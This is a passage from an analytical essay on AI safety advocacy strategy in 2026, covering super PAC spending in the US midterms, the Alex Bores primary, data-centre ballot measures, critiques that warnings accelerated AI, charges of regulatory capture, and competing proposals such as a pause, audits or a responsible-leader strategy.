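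Green-Lowe kept his list of names semi-private, so outsiders can't easily check the count, and he was raising money for advocacy when he published the count. Most institutional donors in AI safety turned down his group, the Center for AI Policy, and it closed for lack of money. He sees this as part of a general failure to fund advocacy. A donor might answer that rejecting one lobbying group doesn't mean rejecting lobbying in general.

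### The outside game and the wider coalition

MIRI's hopes depend on officials' understanding, but it also expects a confrontation. It advises that workable plans involve telling AI companies "no". A company may welcome an official who wants to talk about testing, but it has strong reason to resist one who can stop a launch, and that official will need political support to withstand the resistance.

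Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, looks to the public for that support. She argues that the safety community has neglected public campaigns, and that they complement private advice by widening the range of measures insiders can propose. She thinks a pause suits such campaigns because people can understand the demand without technical training.

So far the crowds have been small. Transformer estimated that Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest in San Francisco where Elmore spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The essay attributes the low turnout to the focus on extinction. In a 2025 poll by the research organisation Seismic, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, while job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked fairly high. The essay argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have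 the most leverage over large companies, so the safety community should join forces with people who are angry about jobs, children's safety and data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI.

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, is willing to take "side roads" to get there. Both assume that people who join over concerns about a data centre will later support a measure against superintelligence, or at least not oppose it.

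Social Change Lab tested part of this in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults. It compared different ways of framing the case for action on AI, and the extinction framing mobilised people least. That supports Sherman's approach, but it doesn't show whether people who join him because of another worry will go on to support his final goal. A trial on the general public is also weak evidence about legislators, more than a hundred of whom had signed a statement that cites the risk of extinction.

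Leicht wants advocates to build alliances but opposes a popular movement. He told Transformer that a movement that takes up everybody's complaints could end up dropping existential risk, because the demands that rally a crowd are often poor policy. He considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the community's best assets, and thinks a badly run movement could use up both. McCoy replied that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

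Expert credibility is easy to damage. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted those words. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning did not produce the violence people might have feared. Opponents can still use such an attack against every group that talks about extinction.

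### Two sides with money

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of political power applied to AI. Both sides fought them through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but are not allowed to coordinate with candidates.

The AI industry moved first, in August 2025, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100m in pledges. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) quotes its aim of opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent heavily to prevent regulation. Two former members of Congress founded Public First as a counterweight, and it backed candidates who wanted stricter rules. Two smaller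 groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, later joined in support of regulation.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that super PACs in favour of regulation spent $44.4m campaigning for or against federal candidates, while those against it spent $27.9m. These figures cover spending reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November, and final reports were not due until December. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals. Public First, which favours regulation, says it spent more than $63m, and Leading the Future, which opposes it, spent at least $54m. The difference may lie in spending that the federal count leaves out, such as the $2m or more that Leading the Future put into Florida's race for governor. In both sets of figures, the side that wanted regulation spent more.

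Much of that money came from a frontier developer. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80m, half of it from Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) accordingly treats both networks, with more than $180m in donations between them, as part of one industry buying influence. Colin McGlynn of the campaign group Demand Progress Action told The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that he would rather none of these committees existed, but was glad some of the money favoured regulation. A safety group that relies on Anthropic's money may find it hard to say no to Anthropic.

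### The defeat of Alex Bores

The hardest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI. When he and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, announced their campaigns in the same week, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) described them as AI safety champions.

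Leading the Future made an example of Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that its first advertisement against him accused him of handing power to "dysfunctional bureaucrats" and inaccurately claimed that he had backing from groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The network spent about $8m against him. An affiliate of Public First spent $15m to support him, and Ynet (2026) puts the total from supporters of regulation at $19m. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%.

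Both sides could find some comfort in this. A legislator considering an AI bill could see that sponsoring it might draw $8m of attack advertising. On the other hand, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If so, the attack may have raised his profile and his share of the vote, though the $15m from his allies must also have helped. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry had spent its money to replace one supporter of regulation with another.

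The aftermath hurt Leading the Future more than the result helped it. Brockman had given $25m and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after OpenAI staff protested. The donation had caused him trouble inside his own company, though as far as outsiders can tell, the protest did not change his mind about regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October the network had gone a whole quarter without new donations, and another major donor, Ron Conway, regretted having given.

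Brockman's position also shows why people who think safety advice needs political power behind it distrust statements of concern. In September he signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump on OpenAI's behalf, while the group he had helped fund was still spending millions to elect candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI said his donation was personal. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders were paying lip service to regulation because they could see where public opinion was.

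### Who won in November

NDTV Profit gives the results for the two large networks and Gage those for the two small ones, as they stood a few days after the vote:

| Group | Position on AI rules | Record in races for Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | Stricter rules | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
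| Tomorrow Together | Stricter rules, limits on data centres | All 6 candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules, against candidates the industry backs | All 5 candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's success rate mostly reflects its choice of candidates. Many were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI. Some did not share its views. Byron Donalds, its candidate for governor of Florida, endorsed state regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal guardrails. It also gave $200,000 in support to Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. It did badly when it backed someone in a hard race. Together with an allied super PAC, it spent about $4.8m on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

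The two small groups' perfect record looks more impressive, but the national mood favoured them. Democrats took both houses of Congress, and Ynet counts four Republican seats that changed hands after the campaign for regulation targeted them. A swing towards the Democrats could have decided most of the eleven races regardless of what the AI groups spent. It can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm had endorsed. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Gomez and spent $300,000 on Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But this is only one race, and voters may have had other reasons to replace him.

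The money also went mostly to primaries, which received about 74% of spending on federal candidates up to 20 October, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarizes an analysis by the broadcaster CNBC. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, found that both large networks had largely withdrawn from general elections. The November results are therefore better evidence of how voters felt than of what super PAC spending could achieve.

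### What the voters were angry about

NBC's exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other polls make the issue look minor. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October survey in which under 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that ranked them tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change. These polls asked different questions. Voters can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important, and for most people that was the cost of living or a closely related issue. AI had become more important to voters, but it didn't decide many votes by itself.

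The results of local ballot measures on data centres were clearer. Gage counted 41 measures, of which 40 went against the industry. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85*, written a few days later, reported 44 out of 45 completed counts in ten states. No national authority adds up local ballots, so the totals depend on which measures a source includes and when it stopped counting, but no source counted more than one win for the industry. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval for new sites or changed the zoning rules.

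The campaigns against data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and the local environment. In Texas, Clayton Tucker won the election for state agriculture commissioner after promising to fight data centres, because ranchers feared for their water. Ynet reports that 659 Democratic election advertisements mentioned data centres in this cycle, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. It attributes the regulation campaign's success to shifting the focus from a remote fear of extinction to everyday problems such as lost jobs and noisy buildings. The Center for AI Safety has an interest in showing that voters were thinking about catastrophe, but it says it is hard to tell how much the risks of AI itself affected their choices.

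Some of the public's worry extends beyond local construction. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it, and 32% disagreed. A bare majority therefore supports something close to what Elmore asks for. But people who tell a pollster they want a pause may not care enough to base their vote on it.

Politicians did change their positions. David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium on data centres until his Republican opponent attacked him for it. He then supported one and won, according to HeadTopics' *Democrats who oppose AI data centres win key midterm races across US*. Nobody needed to explain the technology to him, as believers in political pressure would predict. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on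 data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Soon after the vote, Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* He is a weaker example than Crowley, because he had been pushing for AI safety laws for years and may have seen a chance to go further.

Electing sympathetic people is not enough to pass a law. Public First's ten winners make up less than 2% of Congress. They include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote one of Colorado's AI laws, and both know how to draft a bill and get it through a legislature. But a federal bill needs a majority in the House, normally 60 votes out of 100 in the Senate, and a president who doesn't veto it. Opponents can block it at any one of these points. This helps Leading the Future, which can benefit from a legislator who owes it a hearing even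 if he doesn't always vote its way.

Advocates of pressure can reply that legislators will remember how voters felt. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. That fear could last as long as the public mood does and make a committee chair bolder than Green-Lowe imagined when he wrote about Microsoft. It would help most with measures that voters can see.

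### What the persuaders answer

People who put explanation first see a weakness in relying on pressure, because an official who acts because voters are angry will do what calms them, which may have little effect on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety makes this point about data centres. If some states block them, developers will build in other states, and if the whole country does, they will go abroad. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more capable models out of the same computers, so a dangerous system might arrive before a shortage of data centres slows anyone down. Preventing a catastrophe may therefore require rules about how companies develop AI, and neighbourhood campaigns are not asking for those.

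The restrictions may still do some good, because more computing power is one of the main ways of making AI more capable, and making data centres slower or more expensive to build could delay that. But a legislator who voted for the restrictions because of her constituents' electricity bills loses her reason to support them when a developer offers to pay the bills. OpenAI published new commitments to the communities around its data centres within days of the election. Cheaper electricity wouldn't have satisfied her if she had understood the argument about superintelligence.

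Those who favour persuasion also worry that political pressure makes enemies. Leading the Future ran into this problem when it tried to work with both parties and hired a Democratic strategist who had worked for Chuck Schumer. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that this was "a slap in the face", even though the group wanted the light regulation Trump favours. A safety group that helps Democrats win seats can expect a colder reception, and it will need the White House's cooperation while Trump is president. Democrats spent more than three times as much as Republicans on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. In the states for which the Cato Institute gives figures, voters who called AI a major factor were also more likely to vote Democratic.

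The issue has not yet split neatly along party lines. A Republican pushed Crowley into supporting a moratorium, and Hawley, Moran and Donalds are all Republicans. Public First supported candidates from both parties, though several of its Republicans lost. If AI safety does become a Democratic cause, advocates will have stronger allies in one party but may lose influence with the other. Advisers who have spent years earning the trust of officials in both parties may then lose it because of the campaigners.

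At least one candidate has won after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat, did so three weeks before Michigan elected him to the Senate, and described the matter as "the existential crisis of our time". He might have won without saying it in such a good year for Democrats, and the Center for AI Safety notes that support for measures this strong comes mostly from his wing of the party. But other candidates have now seen that a politician can ask for the ban in a competitive state and still win.

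## The case that the strategy speeds AI up, provokes resistance or lacks an agreed message

El-Sayed's victory is good news for the safety community only if politicians who take superintelligence seriously try to prevent it. Some critics expect them to build it instead. Others doubt that the community can win people over, either because outsiders see it as a small, well-funded group seeking power or because its members give officials contradictory advice.

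### Whether the warnings created the companies

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the safety community's warnings inspired the companies it now wants to restrain. He says the community spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful, and that ambitious people then set out to build it. In 2013 he raised this worry with two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI at the time. As he remembers it, both knew the argument and accepted that their campaign might make things worse, but neither explained why the good it did would outweigh the harm.

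He offers the founding of three companies as evidence. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, was a MIRI donor and met the company's founder at a MIRI event. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the community, also invested early. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic, citing the community's ideas about alignment.

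The founders' statements support much of this. In 2014, Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (*To slow down or not?*, The Straits Times), and he now runs an AI developer. In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his harshest critics, but he was in a position to know. Anthropic wrote in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it builds large models partly because it thinks safety research needs them.

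But fear of AI alone was not enough to make anyone start a company. In a May 2015 email made public in their later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He evidently believed that AI would be powerful, that it was coming anyway, and that his own group would handle it better than Google. The safety community had done a lot to spread the first belief. Someone who accepted MIRI's present message, that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, would have had little reason to found OpenAI. But campaigners can't make people accept the whole message, and OpenAI's founders accepted that AI would be powerful while deciding that they could manage the danger.

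Some of the funding Landau-Taylor cites came too late to have caused the founding of OpenAI or Anthropic, though it may have helped both grow. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was the community's main funder, directed $30m to OpenAI in 2017, and FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, invested $500m in Anthropic soon after it started. Recruitment may also have helped the companies grow. Landau-Taylor says that from 2015 to 2022 the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, openly backed a pipeline that supplied the AI companies with talented researchers.

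Without the warnings, somebody would probably have built similar systems, but later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that less than a decade ago, training a language model took only a handful of graphics processors. A university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT, which OpenAI made in 2018, so other researchers would probably have found the method before long. Making the models enormous took far more money than a university has. Google had the money, but without OpenAI it would have had one less rival pushing it to move quickly. Anthropic made the competition fiercer, though its founders were already building such models at OpenAI. Nobody can say with confidence how many years earlier the systems arrived because of the warnings.

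Even if the warnings sped AI up, they may have done more good than harm, because they also drew people into research on controlling it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people would have worked on alignment for 25 years without the warnings, and that 300 people work on it for 15 years with them. The total rises from 500 person-years to 4,500, despite the lost decade. The extra work helps only if the new researchers work on the right problems, and several people who answered Landau-Taylor doubted that most do. One of them gave himself roughly a 25% chance of success even with a century to build up the field.

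Landau-Taylor argues that people who wanted AI to go slower made it go faster. He doesn't claim that the acceleration has doomed anyone, and he sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near. If he were convinced it was coming soon, he would want it sooner, because he thinks American institutions are in decline and a delay of five or ten years would leave a less competent government to deal with it. Someone who shares his view of institutions might even welcome the acceleration.

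His readers mostly rejected the idea that a delay is useless. Many supporters of a slowdown want time for technical research, which can accumulate even while governments get worse. A commenter in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, expected dangerous AI to cause a series of smaller disasters first, and thought slower development would give people more time to learn from each one.

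The objection also applies less to people who address companies now. Few investors had thought about superintelligence in 2013. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3bn in the largest public share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Another speech about how powerful AI will become is unlikely to increase investors' interest much.

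### What a convinced government would do

Landau-Taylor expects persuasion to misfire in the same way with governments. He writes that for a hundred years the US government has responded to every powerful new technology by developing it for military use. If campaigners convince it that AI will decide humanity's future, he expects it to take over the research, probably through the military and with the same researchers. A precedent is the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about uranium that Albert Einstein signed.

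His prediction depends on governments not restraining a technology they develop. Governments can do both. Some have developed nuclear weapons, for example, but they don't usually let private companies build them. A military monopoly on frontier AI would at least reduce the number of developers, which matters for a measure that a single holdout can defeat. But it would do nothing about holdouts abroad and would probably alarm China.

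Events up to December 2026 don't settle the matter. President Trump's administration treats AI as a contest with China, and Trump has called the fear that AI could take over the world a "hoax", as The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports. The United States is therefore racing without having accepted the argument about extinction, so campaigners can't have started this race by persuading it. The same administration restricted Anthropic's model Fable in June 2026, lifted the restrictions within weeks and opened a dialogue on AI with China in September, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Burnham, who seems closer to being convinced, has asked for international guardrails. But Landau-Taylor was writing about an American government that believes superintelligence is achievable, and no one has yet seen how such a government would behave.

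His critics gave several reasons for expecting a better outcome. One compared annual spending on safety research, which he put at about $0.1bn, with spending on making AI more capable, which he put at about $200bn. A government could increase safety spending a hundredfold for about $10bn, whereas an extra $100bn would increase spending on capabilities by only half. So a government that came to care much more about both would probably speed up safety research more. The argument works only if there are enough good researchers and projects to use the money.

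Another critic thought that the community should have approached the military years ago. He argued that officers are used to thinking about adversaries and don't share Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, but admitted that they might invest in AI anyway. A third pointed out that most policy groups ask for transparency, safety research and the groundwork for international agreements rather than a halt, and that these measures could be useful whether or not they slow anything down.

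Landau-Taylor wants people who fear AI to focus instead on making institutions competent, for instance by getting officials who understand the fields they regulate. Such reforms would be useful whenever superintelligence arrives, but they take a long time. If the companies are only a few years from building it, as many supporters of persuasion think, the reforms would come too late.

### Outsiders who see a bid for power

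Richard Ngo published a gentler criticism while working at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argues that the safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, prefers to hire people who share its concerns, recruits students and tries to keep some research secret. He isn't accusing anyone of selfishness, and he grants that every group needs some power to get anything done.

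Ngo does think the community goes further in seeking power than most advocacy groups. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps with almost any result. Many also believe the rest of the world will react too late, and they concentrate on reaching elites. Ngo doesn't measure how much power other movements seek, so this comparison is his impression. Trade unions and churches also raise money and recruit the young.

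Ngo also argues that people resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, whatever their motives. Outsiders can't easily check a stated motive, and people who want power often find good arguments for having it, so it makes sense for outsiders to look at who would end up with more control. His examples of the backlash include criticism of companies that withheld their models, criticism of the field's reliance on billionaire philanthropists, journalism that treated AI safety as something like a conspiracy, and a movement to accelerate open-source AI. That movement also had other motives, since open models are useful to people who have never heard of the safety community.

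Ngo's third claim is that the struggle will get harder as more people realize how much control over AI is worth and skilled political operators join in. They may then outmaneuver a small group that relies on holding influential positions. He cites as an early sign of this contest that safety advocates had already helped to found three leading AI companies.

His first remedy is for advocates to put more effort into work that outsiders accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing anyone from gaining too much control over AI. His second is to care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether those officials are competent, because he expects competent people to see the danger as the technology improves. He later added that people who think it is their job to ensure a good outcome will try to control others, provoke resistance and then feel they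 need still more control. He would rather they contributed things that help if the wider world cooperates.

One reader concluded that this advice missed the main cause of conflict. He argued that American voters are already split into two hostile camps, so any issue that becomes prominent will divide them by party, however politely its advocates behave. He thought only electoral reform, such as proportional voting, would change that. Until then, advocates have to weigh the prominence they need to get laws passed against the polarisation it brings. If he is right, one of Ngo's own remedies, informing the public, makes polarisation worse by making the issue more prominent.

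Some evidence supports this view. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) describes how Democrats in Congress criticized the Trump administration's use of AI in government and demanded that its cost-cutting team stop using it, while supporting lawful uses of the technology. The essay presents this as a case of one party's actions determining the other's position. This opposition arose without a safety group provoking it. In November 2026, Democrats won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to restrict data centres. The Week cites a report that the industry now expects congressional Democrats to summon its executives to hearings.

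Voters have split less over AI than politicians have. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* describes voters' concerns about AI as still mostly non-partisan, and Hawley's support for a moratorium shows that a Republican can take the stricter side. Ngo's advice to value competence is useful either way, since officials from either party may be able to respond sensibly in a crisis.

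### Charges of capture and bought influence

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets lawmakers or regulators to serve its interests. Critics of AI safety often use the term for a particular form of it, in which big companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. They made the accusation again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers to slow down.

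Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, called the proposal self-serving because competitors were catching up. He also suspected that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" before the companies sold shares to the public. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, was milder. He said that if Anthropic and OpenAI had dangerous models in their labs, they should stop building them and not ask regulators for special treatment.

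Sacks's challenge is partly fair, but a company that stops alone may let a rival take the lead. Amodei therefore asked for coordination, along with exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise forbid companies to agree on a slower pace. Such an agreement among the leading companies would raise antitrust suspicions even if they meant well. Altman supported the slowdown but saw no need to wait for an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*

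Critics on the left worry more about whose problems get attention. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 commentary in *Science*, noted that large companies were reportedly investing in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Researchers who study such harms, including bias, usually call their field AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety and AI ethics as proceeding largely separately. Campaign Legal Center objected to the industry's money in its complaint about the midterms.

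Landau-Taylor, who is not on the left, describes the money and the personal ties involved. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, $10.5m for work on AI governance. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend it as he saw fit. Matheny is a longtime effective altruist who studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was briefly a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic's public mission. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

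These ties don't show that anybody's advice was wrong, and some of those involved acted to limit conflicts of interest. Matheny resigned as a trustee to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board when the Amodeis founded a competitor. But an official who receives the same advice from a think tank, an advocacy group and a company may think she has heard three independent opinions when the same donor funds two of them. Segerie's advice to let officials hear the case from independent people is hard to carry out in a field with so few large donors.

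Looking at what a company asks for is more useful than guessing at its motives, and a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 makes this possible. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has long followed the company and often praises it, judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that passing the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

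Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had supported California's law on frontier AI, delayed its model Mythos, backed limits on chip exports and refused to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these were real sacrifices. They are good evidence that profit isn't Anthropic's only motive, but a company that makes them can still write a bill that favours itself. The most damaging evidence of capture in this episode came from safety advocates who had read the draft, so at least some safety advocates are willing to criticize a company that shares their fears.

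### Stopping every company or keeping one ahead

Even a trusted adviser has to decide what to recommend, and Landau-Taylor says that the safety community has no agreed platform. Some members want laws that require AI models to pass safety tests, while others call such tests "safetywashing", a show of caution that makes dangerous work look acceptable. Some want to keep Western countries ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China. Opponents of the community have the same complaint. Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu that their company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world, but the three write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they can find no single text that states the community's argument.

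The disagreement goes back to at least 2024, when the research group FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study based on interviews with 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that a misaligned AI might take over, but more of them disputed the standard views than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen interviews can show a range of opinion but not how common each opinion is. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 put advocacy, policy and governance first, but people who share that priority can still want opposite policies.

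Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes a public debate about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, over whether to convince developers to stop making AI more capable or to make sure that the most responsible developers are in the lead. The two sides had been part of the same community for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* once compared this to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one community and go to the same parties, since two of the largest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

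People who favour a responsible leader start from the belief that somebody will build superintelligence soon. After six AI companies signed a safety accord with the White House, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the LessWrong author CA23, tries to reconstruct the rest of the plan from the company's behaviour. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, spend its lead on alignment research and use much more powerful AI for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not described its plan in these words, and Zvi thinks it doesn't have a plan.

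CA23 opposes this strategy but lists several points in its favour. The strategy is one of the few plans that cover the whole path to lasting safety. Anthropic's models seem better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use, commercial success gives the company influence over policy, and its example has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. If the risk of misalignment turned out to be negligible, the strategy might be the best one available.

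How much safety a careful company gains from being first depends heavily on the size of its lead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when the company needs to use it. In November Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and a delay of that length would use up more than the expected lead. A careful company with no lead has to choose between falling behind and hurrying like everyone else. Supporters can reply that a company loses less ground by delaying if its rivals slow down too, but then safety comes from coordination among the companies rather than from being first.

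Advocates of stopping AI development think the plan is reckless even if it works as intended. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". In an interview Shapira published as *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore says nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that by late November critics were accusing Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning a plan that ends with people handing power to AI systems, and that Amodei answered them at length.

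Much of this disagreement comes from different views of how hard alignment is. Zvi thinks Anthropic looks very good to people who believe that careful engineering and a sincere concern for safety will be enough. If alignment is much harder than that, a more responsible company would document its work better but still end in the same disaster.

The two sides also differ on which outcome advocates can influence. On Greenblatt's revised estimates, a strong international agreement would reduce the risk of takeover by about 26 percentage points. If having the most careful company in the lead would reduce the risk by only five points, working for that lead would do more good only if it were more than five times as likely to succeed as working for the agreement. Someone could still favor working for the lead because they think a deal with China is nearly impossible, or because they expect a careful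 leader to reduce the risk by much more than five points.

### The rival requests

In late 2026, people seeking limits on AI were making at least four different requests of governments. MIRI and David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, wanted frontier development to end everywhere. Krueger called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium and told The Indian Express that regulation would not be enough. PauseAI US asked for a treaty that pauses frontier development until it is safe to continue. Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in Britain without waiting for other countries.

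Amodei wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. On 30 November he proposed a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before release. Government agencies or licensed private auditors would test the models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any that proved too dangerous. Independent experts would also work inside each company with the same access as employees. UA.News reports that Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become.

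Some of these proposals are compatible. A legislator can vote for audits this year and support a treaty next year, and auditors might find the evidence that makes a treaty possible. Proposals conflict more when one of them helps a single company pull ahead, because a person who wants every company to stop can't also want Anthropic to go faster. People also disagree about private auditors, because a company that pays its own auditor has some influence over it. Requiring auditors to hold a licence that the government can withdraw would weaken that influence.

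Advocates also disagree about when to accept a compromise. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* discusses GAAIA, a federal bill. Leicht argued that passing it would start building the federal institutions the country needs, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to write something better would lose time. Before the midterms, House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were sceptical, so the parties' interests mattered more than the advocates' dispute. Democrats have since won Congress, so those who wanted to wait can now try for a better law, but they still need Trump's signature.

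When experts give contradictory advice, officials can easily choose the least demanding option. A minister who hears one expert ask for a worldwide ban and another for better testing can adopt the testing and truthfully say she followed expert advice. Supporters of a ban would consider this a failure, or even harmful if it made the public feel safe.

### Backing one measure for different reasons

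People can agree on a particular measure without settling the principles behind it, as when people of different faiths and none support the same law against cruelty to animals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed this approach for AI policy, hoping it would let people worried about present harms and people worried about distant catastrophe work together where their recommendations overlap.

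An October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence shows how wide such an agreement can be. Transformer reported that Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and an adviser to the pope all supported it. They could do so without agreeing on a theory of alignment or on other issues.

The companies reached a smaller agreement in September 2026. Altman matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the idea. Amodei wanted evaluators as part of a slower pace, while Nadella wanted to ensure that a handful of companies would not control AI, so each could support the measure without accepting the other's reasons.

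Outside testing backed by a power to block releases might also win support from both sides of the quarrel over Anthropic. People who want a responsible company in the lead can support it because it holds back careless rivals, while those who want every company to stop gain an authority that can say no. The second group may still refuse for fear of safetywashing. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that campaigners shouldn't trust an industry or let it set the terms of debate, a lesson he took from climate politics.

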